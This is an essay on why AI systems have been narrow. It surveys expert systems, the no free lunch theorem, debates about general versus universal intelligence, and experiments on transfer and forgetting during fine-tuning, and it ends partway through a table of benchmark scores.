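# Why AI systems are narrow: technical limits, economic incentives and the contest between general and specialised machines

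## Narrow machines and the explanations offered for them

A narrow AI system performs well on one task, or a few related tasks, and cannot do others until someone rebuilds or retrains it. For most of the history of artificial intelligence, nearly every program that worked was narrow. A chess program, for example, could not plan a route. Since about 2020, large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, have changed that. A single model can translate a letter, write software and explain a contract. Companies and laboratories still build specialised systems, however. Researchers disagree about why AI was narrow for so long, and therefore about whether narrow systems will remain in use.

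The usual metaphor for a narrow AI system is the "idiot savant", an obsolete nineteenth-century medical term for a person with one striking talent, such as music or mental arithmetic, and severe disability in most other things. Doctors now call the condition savant syndrome. Medical writers generally credit the phrase to John Langdon Down's lectures of 1887, but *The idiot savant story* (Dawson, 2012) traced it back to the physician Edouard Seguin in 1870, who wrote of "the useless protrusion of a single faculty".

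Writers on AI borrowed the phrase for machines with similarly uneven abilities. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2015) observed that the translation engines of the day produced fast, mediocre translations and could not answer basic questions about a text they had just translated. He advised readers to think of them "more as idiot savants than fluent thinkers". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) still uses the metaphor, taking up the philosopher Susan Schneider's category of "savant" AI, meaning systems with superhuman ability in restricted applications and far less than human ability elsewhere. The metaphor describes uneven ability without explaining it, and it fits a little loosely. A human savant has weak general abilities beside the strong one, whereas a translation engine of 2015 had no general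 abilities, and uneven ability within one general model is a different phenomenon again.

### From general problem solvers to expert systems

The founders of the field set out to build general machines. In a 1958 speech quoted in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025), Herbert Simon predicted that in "a visible future" machines would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The year before, Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had begun work on the General Problem Solver, a program meant to apply one method to many problems.

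Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992) illustrates the method with a journey. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks the most important difference, and chooses the action that best reduces it. If a traveller in Pittsburgh wants to be in California, more than 2,000 miles away, the program chooses a flight. The traveller has no ticket and is not at the airport, so each of those obstacles becomes a new problem, which the program handles in the same way. The procedure is not specific to travel, but a programmer had to set up every problem beforehand by listing the possible actions and the relevant facts, and knowing what to list is often most of the work.

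Another obstacle was the number of possible plans. If ten actions are possible at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible twenty-step plans. A general-purpose system would run out of time and memory long before it reached a sensible decision, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history of the period in Communications of the ACM. Researchers therefore limited their programs to much simpler worlds. The best-known result was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which conversed in English about a simulated table of coloured blocks. Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never robust, even within its simulated world.

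According to Roitblat, most researchers had stopped pursuing general intelligence directly by the end of the 1960s and turned to single problems, and then to single problems with economic value. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, longstanding critics of the field, saw this as a retreat. Their *From Socrates to Expert Systems* dates the trouble to about 1970, when programs failed to understand children's stories because they lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Researchers then withdrew, the brothers argue, to fields where everyday common sense hardly matters, such as the analysis of chemical spectra.

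Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work at Stanford, saw it as a discovery rather than the withdrawal the Dreyfus brothers saw. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he argued that general problem solvers were too weak to support high performance and that an expert's power comes mainly from specialist knowledge. He cited human problem solvers, who look "weak and shallow" outside their specialities. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist.

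This view led to expert systems, which were programs intended to hold an expert's knowledge of one field, usually as several hundred rules of the form "if these findings, then this conclusion". Feigenbaum's example was PUFF, which diagnosed lung disorders. His colleagues took MYCIN, an earlier program for blood infections and meningitis, removed its rules about infectious disease, and kept the part that reasons from rules to conclusions. They then wrote 55 new rules with a lung specialist, working from 100 cases. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with human experts between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly a match was defined. The work took under 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. The reasoning part was fairly general and easy to reuse, so PUFF's narrowness came from its rules.

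MYCIN shows how narrow these programs were. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", called them "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond their intended scope and usually gave no sign when they had reached its limits. If told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of untreated diarrhoea long before then. McCarthy traced such failures to the limits of what the program could represent. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death.

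Businesses still bought expert systems. A prominent example was XCON, which turned customers' orders for computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation into manufacturing plans, at first with 480 rules. The company estimated that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989 it also employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Communications of the ACM attributes the collapse of the market to this kind of burden, since customers who had bought software to automate expertise found that they needed new experts to maintain it. Another large project of the decade, Doug Lenat's Cyc, aimed instead to write down everyday knowledge as a whole, at an estimated 2,000 years of human effort, after which the system would learn the rest by reading. Cyc now holds 30 million rules but never became able to learn this way.

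### What the terms cover

A general model is a single trained model that people can ask to do a very wide range of tasks. Large language models are the main example. A specialised system is one whose makers aimed its data, design or training at a single field. It may be built from scratch, like PUFF, or adapted from a general model. A specialised system need not be narrow, since a language model adapted for legal work can usually still write a recipe.

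People who argue about narrowness often confuse what a system can do, what its makers built it to do, and what people use it for or allow it to do. These differed for MYCIN. Its makers built it to recommend antibiotics, but its reasoning component could do more, as PUFF showed. In tests it scored better than practising physicians and level with specialists in bacterial disease, so the fact that nobody had put it into regular use when McCarthy wrote was a poor guide to its ability. Some of the experts he consulted wanted a way to keep it up to date with new diseases and drugs before it was used, and others distrusted a program that did not recognise its own limits.

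For modern systems, the answers to the same three questions depend on how developers train the system. In pretraining, the broadest stage, a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, often billions) receives a huge body of text and repeatedly predicts the next fragment. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. The network picks up grammar, facts and some skill at reasoning because all of these help with prediction. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a particular use, such as hospital letters. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This works most readily when a computer can check the result, for example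 by running tests on a program the network has written.

Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, to keep much of the ability at a fraction of the size. A smaller model costs less to run, which matters because a developer pays for training once but pays for inference, the running of the finished model, every time somebody uses it.

These methods make it much easier to narrow a model than to widen one. A firm can adapt a general model to its own field relatively easily, by fine-tuning it or connecting it to the firm's documents. According to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), extending a specialist model to general use typically means rebuilding from a more general architecture. Many specialised products are therefore built on a general model, so one cannot tell from a count of products on the market whether general or specialised machines are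 winning.

### Three explanations and what they predict

**The technical explanation** is that machines are narrow because nobody yet knows how to make them broadly competent. Marcus held a pure version of this view. He saw no limit in principle ("carbon isn't magical") and considered three ways forward: bigger and faster computers, better learning algorithms with more data, or an understanding of the built-in assumptions that evolution gave the human brain. He favoured the third. His examples of what no machine could yet do were passing an eighth-grade science exam and writing an essay good enough for a freshman composition class. General models now do both easily, mainly because of the first two approaches. Marcus favoured the wrong approach, but the technical explanation held up fairly well, since the narrowness he described did turn out to be temporary.

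**The economic explanation** is that broad machines are possible, but narrow ones will persist because they are cheaper, more reliable or easier to sell. A company that needs to sort invoices gains nothing from a sorter that can also discuss philosophy. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) describe a selection process in which buyers reject models that cost too much, or fail too often in the field that matters to them, and choose systems that fit it better.

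*Economy of Minds* (2026) gives some idea of how this could work. It describes a small simulated market in which AI agents bid in auctions for control of financial research tasks. The researchers gave one agent all four available tools, for searching company filings, searching the web, parsing pages and retrieving information, and expected that it might take over. But the specialised agents stayed active and frequently outbid it. The researchers think this happened because the generalist had to spread a limited set of written instructions across the whole job, while each specialist's instructions closely suited one part. The result only partly supports the economic explanation, because the market was artificial and the generalist's handicap concerned quality at least as much as price.

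**The limit in principle** is the stronger claim that no system with finite resources can be excellent at everything. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby stated a version of it as an "iron law" tying intelligence about one thing to stupidity about others. Goldfeder and colleagues argue from arithmetic. If a system divides a fixed amount of learning energy *E* evenly among *N* tasks, each task receives *E/N*, which approaches zero as *N* grows without bound. A rival that spends all of *E* on a few tasks should therefore beat it on those. Taken literally, the conclusion is hard to dispute. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who do not object to the idea of general intelligence as a matter of degree, also accept that no finite entity could achieve every goal in every environment. The contested step is applying this conclusion to the tasks people want done, which are finite in number and overlap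 a good deal, so energy spent on one may also help with another.

The three explanations predict different outcomes, as general models improve, for a program that only reads one type of medical scan. If the obstacle was technical, general models should catch up with the program and its maker should eventually stop selling it. Specialised systems should likewise disappear across the economy. If the economic explanation is right, a general model may match the program or even read scans better, but hospitals will keep the program wherever it still costs less to run or is simpler to buy. If the limit is one of principle, the program will always read scans better, because its maker can apply each new advance to scans alone. All three explanations could be right about different tasks, which is one reason the dispute has lasted.

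A specialised system may survive because it is the best available, the cheapest, or the only one the rules permit, so its survival alone does not show that it is the best. Establishing that requires a direct comparison on fresh cases, with both sides given the same information. Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised designs for data such as tables, graphs and protein structures. Where direct tests existed, he traced apparent ties to unequal information, test questions that had leaked into the training data, or calculations that another program had performed for the language model.

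Cost should be measured separately from accuracy, since two equally accurate systems can differ enormously in price. Rezaee cites an experiment in which Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems. The small models that remained forecast at least as well as the originals and took up to a thousand times less time to train and run. A fair comparison would also include the cost of upkeep, which proved too much for the expert-system companies' customers.

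Laws, contracts and approval procedures can show that a narrow system is used because it is the one permitted, which no accuracy test will detect. A hospital that may buy only an approved device will keep buying it after a general model outperforms it on every scan, and its orders will look the same as those of a hospital that chose the device on merit.

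## Whether one system can be good at everything

If a system can excel at one task only by being worse at others, specialised machines will still have a role however much general models improve. Some writers infer this trade-off from how minds evolved, others from a rule of engineering or a theorem about learning. The theorem has the most influence on the debate, and people often think it proves more than it does.

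### Tooby's iron law and Kelly's trade-offs

Tooby (2015) argued in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that a program clever about one thing is stupid about others. He attributed this to the brain being tiny compared with a vast universe full of structure. Natural selection therefore favoured small programs that were very useful in one domain, such as reading facial expressions or judging how objects move. A program can stay that small only by ignoring nearly everything else. Tooby concluded that there is no "master algorithm" for general intelligence to discover, and that adding transistors would not produce one.

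The law applies to single programs, however, and Tooby did not conclude that whole systems must be narrow. In his account, evolution built the human mind by bundling many "idiot savants" together. As the bundle grows, it becomes competent at more things, though some incompetence always remains. The law therefore predicts specialised parts but is compatible with a very broad product. The difficulty is deciding which program should take control, as Tooby found halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his terror of falling competed with his need to reach safety. His remarks about the master algorithm look weaker now, because large language models came from roughly the route he ruled out, one training procedure at ever larger scale. A defender of the law could reply that the trained network contains many specialised parts.

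The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued more broadly, in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), that intelligence has many dimensions and that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus on a single scale. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person. Kelly also cited an engineer's maxim that you cannot optimise every dimension at once. A mind designed to do everything would therefore do many jobs adequately but would not excel at any of them.

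The claim about dimensions does not establish the one about trade-offs, and Kelly offered his maxim without a measurement or a proof. A new phone can have a better camera, a faster processor and a longer battery life than a phone from 2010. Designers have to sacrifice one quality for another only when they are close to the limit of what their budget and knowledge allow, and in 2017 nobody knew how far AI was from that limit. People who do well on verbal tests also usually do well on spatial and reasoning tests, a correlation that the psychologist Charles Spearman called the g-factor (Legg and Hutter, *Universal Intelligence*, 2007).

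### The no free lunch theorem

The nearest thing to a proof is the no free lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple version. Take a finite set of possible inputs, each with one correct label out of *k* possible labels. A learner sees the correct labels for some of the inputs and guesses the rest. Now assume that every possible way of labelling the inputs is equally likely. Every learner then has the same expected error on the unseen inputs:

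expected error = (*k* − 1)/*k*

If all labellings are equally likely, an unseen input is equally likely to have each label, whatever the learner has seen so far. For yes/no questions, any learner's expected accuracy on unseen inputs is therefore one half, the same as tossing a coin.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with oatmeal. Someone wants to use a bowl's temperature, colour and smell to predict whether it will be tasty. Each feature has two values, so there are eight kinds of bowl. The person has tried six kinds and liked none of them. Each of the other two could be tasty or not, which leaves four possibilities. The table shows how often three prediction rules would be right in each case.

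| Are the two untried bowls tasty? | Guess "no, no" | Guess "yes, yes" | Guess "no, yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, no | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| no, yes | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| yes, no | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| yes, yes | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |

Guessing "no, no", which continues the pattern of the first six bowls, does no better on average than guessing "yes, yes", which goes against it. Practitioners often choose between learning methods by testing each on examples they have held back and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert (2020) also points out, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, that under the theorem's assumption they would do equally well on average by keeping the one that does worst.

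Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that no AI could be good at everything computable, and that specialised systems will win. But the theorem doesn't favour specialised systems. If all labellings are equally likely, even a program designed by a leading oatmeal expert averages 50% on the untried bowls, because the bowls already tried carry no information about the others. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, on the same assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would leave a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one. Critics quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald called this the definition of a universe "in which learning is impossible".

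Wolpert uses the assumption that all problems are equally likely as a mathematical tool, to show that a learner's success depends on how well its built-in assumptions match the problems it is given. He agrees that the theorem does not describe the real world.

### What changes when problems have structure

Suppose "no, no" has a 70% probability of being the truth about the oatmeal, and the other three possibilities have 10% each. Guessing "no, no" then gets 80% of the answers right on average, and guessing "yes, yes" gets 20%.

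A learner does better than chance only if the probabilities favour the answers it tends to give. Unequal probabilities alone are not enough. If "no, no" and "yes, yes" each have a probability of 40%, and the two mixed cases 10% each, all three rules again average 50%. Wolpert therefore has a point when he complains that critics cannot dismiss the theorem just by pointing out that the real world is not uniform.

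A similar theorem covers optimisation, in which a program searches for the best of many options, such as the shortest delivery route. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all search methods perform equally well on average across a finite set of equally likely problems. The set must be "closed under permutation", meaning that if you take any problem in it and shuffle the scores among the options, the result is also in the set. Delivery problems don't meet this condition, because two nearly identical routes usually have similar lengths and shuffling would destroy that similarity. Igel and Toussaint consider the condition unlikely to hold for problems people meet in practice.

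Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems from different fields favour the same sort of learner, because real data are mostly simple. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A string of a million ones has a very short program, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. Nearly all possible datasets are like the coin tosses. The chance that a random dataset can be shortened by 20 bits or more is below one in 500,000.

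To test whether real datasets are different, Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on tables of data and on two standard collections of small photographs, then used the networks to compress the labels. For most of the datasets, the compressed labels were far shorter than a plain list of them, even counting the size of the network and the decompression code. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much.

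Another experiment tested a specialised design on data it was not built for. Convolutional networks are designed for images and assume that neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers turned tables about advert clicks and airline delays into small images, with one pixel for each column, so a pixel's position meant nothing. The networks still learned to make good predictions.

Language models also favour simplicity. The researchers used formulas to generate number sequences, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigned to each one. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became longer, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 networks produced simpler sequences than chance would, so part of the preference comes from the network's design rather than from the text it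 learns.

Goldblum and colleagues also questioned the usual advice to pick a small model for a small dataset and a large model for a large one. They combined a small image network with a large one and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination did well on both small and large datasets without anyone having to choose between the networks by hand. In principle, software could choose among far more models. If a program tested 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and kept the best, there would be a more than 99% chance that its estimate of that model's error was off by less than 3.4 percentage points.

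Wolpert objects that arguments from simplicity assume a particular distribution of problems and then derive the desired result. This is a fair description of some of the mathematics. Lattimore and Hutter proved that some learner beats a coin toss if simpler problems are more likely, but they called the result "extremely weak". The compression experiments are more persuasive because they measure the simplicity of real data instead of assuming it.

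They do not show that a general learner will be the best in any given field. The image networks did well on airline delays, but the argument did not require them to beat a program designed for such tables, and a specialist with more accurate assumptions may still learn more from the same examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker theorem that is consistent with this and does not assume that all problems are equally likely. Under this theorem, every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. The theorem does not establish how often such situations arise in work that anyone wants done.

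### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder's best-known co-author is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who now works at AMI Labs. In their paper, Goldfeder and colleagues attack the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for the field's long-term goal. Many definitions of AGI treat humans as the model of a general mind, but they consider human generality an illusion, which persists because people do not notice the tasks they cannot do. Evolution made people good at walking, seeing and handling objects, all of which are hard for machines. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, loses to programs that are not particularly difficult to write, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

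They also argue that generality is intractable. Training on conflicting tasks can make a model worse at each of them, an effect called negative transfer. Finding a good plan in an arbitrary environment can also take an infeasible amount of computation in the worst case. A specialist can avoid many of the worst cases by limiting the situations it handles. The researchers doubt that a system that both folds laundry and predicts how proteins fold could match a protein specialist unless it developed specialised parts of its own.

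Their alternative goal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills, since a list of skills to test would never end. To get there, they favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which let a system simulate the results of an action before taking it.

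Speed of adaptation is worth measuring, because a business would rather have a system that learns its procedures in an hour than one that needs months of retraining. But any score depends on which tasks the testers choose, how much data they supply and what level of skill they require. The paper leaves open what makes a task useful, which is a large part of choosing the tasks.

Their use of the no free lunch theorem has a deeper problem. The theorem is about learners, so it counts against adaptation just as much as against ready-made skill. Averaged over all possible tasks, no system adapts faster than any other. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence avoids this objection only because it is limited to useful tasks, and a supporter of general models can set the same limit. The two sides' goals are then fairly close, since a system that could learn to beat people at anything people do would hardly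 be narrow. They still disagree about whether one model should hold many skills at once or developers should produce a separate specialist for each purpose.

### General and universal intelligence

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wrote that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with him.

Legg and Hutter's definition makes universal intelligence exact. Informally, they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that supplies observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions, such as a game, a puzzle or a job. The formal score adds up the agent's performance in all of them:

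Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward there, and *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with 20. The no free lunch theorem does not apply because the weights are unequal, as Legg and Hutter pointed out to critics who had raised it.

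Universal intelligence scores are a poor guide to usefulness. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it performs superbly in one fairly complex environment and does nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude agent that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has brought the most reward. They were unsure whether humans would outscore some existing learning algorithms, since much of the brain is devoted to processing information from the human senses.

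AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. Even if one could, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) advises against riding in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of our world. A system built for driving would drive better but do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

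The weights are open to dispute. Complexity depends partly on the programming language used to measure it, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that a suitable choice of language can bring any computable strategy arbitrarily close to the maximum score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to using a preference for simplicity to define intelligence at all. These are serious problems for anyone who wants to rank machines by Υ, but they do not affect Hassabis's distinction.

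Hassabis defined general intelligence differently, as the capacity to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He compared the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. On this definition, Carlsen's losses to computers are irrelevant. They show that people are not the best possible chess players, but people can still learn chess.

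Goldfeder and colleagues deny that people have either kind of intelligence, so they reject the charge that they have confused the two. They argue that even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

This is equally true of every specialised machine, so it gives no reason to prefer specialists. Hassabis's claim is also weaker than it sounds. Given unlimited memory, a home computer from the 1980s could run any program too, but nobody would call it intelligent, because it has no way of finding the right program to run. Neither side's definition covers how well a system with a realistic budget learns the tasks that matter, which is what a buyer would want to know.

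The argument has continued as AI has improved. In May 2026 Hassabis said that AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's general model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Two days later Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

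LeCun was applying his own standard, speed of adaptation, and the gap he described is real. The comparison slightly favours the teenager because it leaves out 17 years of learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. The gap is evidence about the technology of 2026 and does not establish a limit in principle.

### All computable tasks and the tasks people pay for

No program can learn to predict every sequence of zeros and ones that a computer can generate. This limit holds in principle and does not depend on averages. An opponent can defeat any prediction program by running a copy of it, reading its next guess and writing down the other digit, over and over. The program gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong, yet a computer can generate that sequence by running the program and reversing each guess.

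*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* considers a more modest goal, predicting every sequence up to a chosen level of complexity. The simplest predictors that can do this are about as complex as the most complex sequences they cover. A predictor must therefore be more complex to cover more sequences, but by much less than Goldfeder and colleagues' division of energy among separate tasks would suggest. Each additional bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of sequences, while the predictor has to grow by only about one bit, because it stores a method for learning the sequences rather than a separate answer for each. However, the result assumes unlimited computing time and data, and a real machine might need far too much of both.

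It has been proved, then, that no system can be good at every computable task. The proof matters little to a hospital, which doesn't need software that can predict a sequence constructed to defeat it. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, makes the same complaint about the no free lunch theorems, calling them uninteresting because nobody needs a machine that performs well in every environment when one that performs well in most would be enough.

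The post then describes how specialists could still win. Suppose a mind has social, spatial and scientific ability, each scored up to 100, and its overall power is the product of the three scores. If the same effort could build a mind with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) or (100, 5, 5), the three minds' powers would be 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised mind would be the best one to build. But this conclusion depends entirely on how much effort each mind is assumed to take. If the same effort could also build (20, 20, 20), the generalist would win easily, with a power of 8,000.

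In the comments, Wei Dai pointed out that people learned to specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, including chemical engineering and programming, before evolution had produced any creature specialised for that work. This would be hard to explain if building a general learner and letting it specialise were a bad way to get specialists. The post's author agreed that humans are extremely successful but doubted that evolution is a good guide to engineering, and added that human society took a long time to reach its present power.

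For reading scans, sorting invoices or writing software, these trade-offs depend largely on whether learning one such task makes a system better or worse at the others. Researchers can measure that effect directly, though no theorem determines how large the trade-offs are.

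## How learning many tasks together helps or harms each one

Negative transfer has a counterpart, positive transfer, in which learning one task makes a network better at another. A network that has learned French, for example, may learn Spanish faster. Experiments have found many cases of both positive transfer, which gives a general model an advantage over a specialist of the same size, and negative transfer, which puts it at a disadvantage.

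### Shared features and conflicting changes

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes features, which are patterns that later layers can use, such as the edges of shapes in a medical scan. A network that analyses both chest and bone scans can use the same edge features for both, so training on chest scans also helps it analyse bone scans.

Sharing also causes the harm. At each step, training computes a gradient for each task, which shows how to change the network's numbers to reduce the error on that task. It then adds the changes for all the tasks and applies the sum. Suppose a network has only two numbers. The best small change for task A is (+1, +2), and the best for task B is (+1, −3). Both changes raise the first number, but they move the second in opposite directions, and the combined change is (+2, −1).

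To a first approximation, a task's progress is proportional to the sum of each number in its own best change multiplied by the matching number in the actual change. Training on task A alone would give 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 units of progress for task A. The combined change gives 1×2 + 2×(−1) = 0, so task A stops improving. Task B still improves, but by 5 units instead of 10.

A larger network can keep tasks apart more easily because training can use some parameters mainly for one task and others mainly for another. In a small network, features that help only one task take up capacity that another task needs. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute negative transfer to conflicting gradients and this competition for capacity. Both effects are real, but their size depends on the tasks and the network, and pooling tasks also has a statistical advantage that may offset them.

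### The James-Stein estimator

Suppose someone wants to estimate *p* separate quantities and has one noisy measurement of each. The noise follows a bell curve with the same known variance, σ², for every quantity. The obvious method is to take each measurement at face value, which gives an expected squared error of σ² per quantity. Around 1960 the statisticians Charles Stein and Willard James found a method with a lower total error whenever *p* is 3 or more:

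estimate = (1 − (*p* − 2)σ²/‖*x*‖²) × *x*

Here *x* is the list of measurements and ‖*x*‖² is the sum of their squares. The formula multiplies every measurement by the same factor, which usually pulls them all towards zero. This works because noise makes measurements further from zero, on average, than the true values, and we can estimate from the whole set how much to shrink each one. The quantities can be unrelated, such as the weight of a parcel, the temperature of a lake and the length of a bridge, provided the noise is the same size in the units used.

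For example, let *p* = 10 and σ = 1, with a true value of 4 for the first quantity and 0 for the other nine. The sum of squares averages 26, of which 16 comes from the true values and 10 from noise. At that average, the factor is 1 − 8/26, or about 0.69. This helps with the nine zeros, since it moves stray measurements closer to the truth. But it turns an accurate measurement of 4 into an estimate of 2.8. Averaging over all possible noise gives these expected squared errors:

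| | Each measurement at face value | James-Stein |
|---|---|---|
| First quantity (true value 4) | 1.00 | 2.90 |
| Other nine together (true value 0) | 9.00 | 4.27 |
| **Total** | **10.00** | **7.17** |

Pooling cuts the total error by 28% but nearly triples the error on the first quantity, so it makes sense for someone who needs all ten estimates but not for someone who cares only about the first. A company whose documents are unlike anyone else's may face the same problem with a general model.

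El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, argue for specialised AI but treat this result as a compelling argument for general systems. They suggest that it may help explain why language models improve when they learn from all sorts of data. But they overstate the result when they write that for any specialised estimators there is a general one with lower error, whatever the true values are. The theorem shows only that pooling beats the obvious method on total error. A specialist that ignores its data and always answers "4" makes no error when the true value is 4, so no pooled method can beat it in every case.

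Their two objections to pooling do not depend on this slip. One is that the theorem accounts for information but not computing, and a general learner may need far more computing than a specialised one. They point out that scientists, too, have organised themselves into specialised communities. The James-Stein formula takes almost no computing, so the objection matters mainly for large networks.

The other objection to pooling data is that one malicious contributor can damage the results for everybody, and combining records from several sources makes it easier to identify the people in them. The James-Stein formula happens to limit the damage one contributor can do, but a neural network has no such built-in limit. If someone replaces one of the ten measurements with 1,000, the James-Stein factor becomes almost exactly 1, and the other nine estimates return to the error they had without pooling.

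### Why fine-tuning causes forgetting

When a network learns several tasks together, each task contributes to every change in the network's weights. Fine-tuning usually drops the old tasks from the training data, so nothing counteracts a change that ruins an old skill. Researchers call this loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting.

How much a model forgets depends partly on where its training answers come from. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce answers that a person or another model wrote, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on a language model with 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They trained dozens of versions on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested each on six unrelated benchmarks. As the new skill improved,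 the old ones stayed nearly intact with reinforcement learning but declined with supervised fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning was on mathematics, even small gains came with sharp losses on the unrelated benchmarks.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller example. They taught a simple network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer. Supervised fine-tuning pushed the network towards an arbitrary selection of correct answers, while reinforcement learning let it keep the correct answers it already tended to give.

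Forgetting closely followed how far the network's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. This distance, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. When the researchers calculated the correct labels that required the least movement and used them for supervised fine-tuning, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so the choice of answers matters more than the choice of algorithm.

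*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. In its simulations with simple bell curves, however, supervised fine-tuning could cause less forgetting if the original model had a single cluster of likely answers. Reinforcement learning did better when there were several clusters, which probably resembles a language model more closely.

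### Mathematics, code and other skills

Mathematics is a popular subject for further training because a computer can check the answers. Three groups further trained the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, focused on supervised fine-tuning and made eight passes through 20,480 solutions. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated both methods with problems from the first group's collection. The table gives percentage scores outside mathematics, before and after training.

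| Study and method | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, supervised | 29.7 → 21.9 | 42.6 → 55.9 | 69.2 → 42.3 |
| Huan and colleagues, reinforcement | 29.7 → 40.6 | 42.6 → 57.7 | 69.2 → 70.0 |
| Ren and colleagues, supervised | 37.5 → 55.1 | 44.1 → 63.3 | 64.2 → 68.9 |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, supervised | 29.4 → 18.8 | 42.4 → 56.1 | 66.2 → 22.0 |
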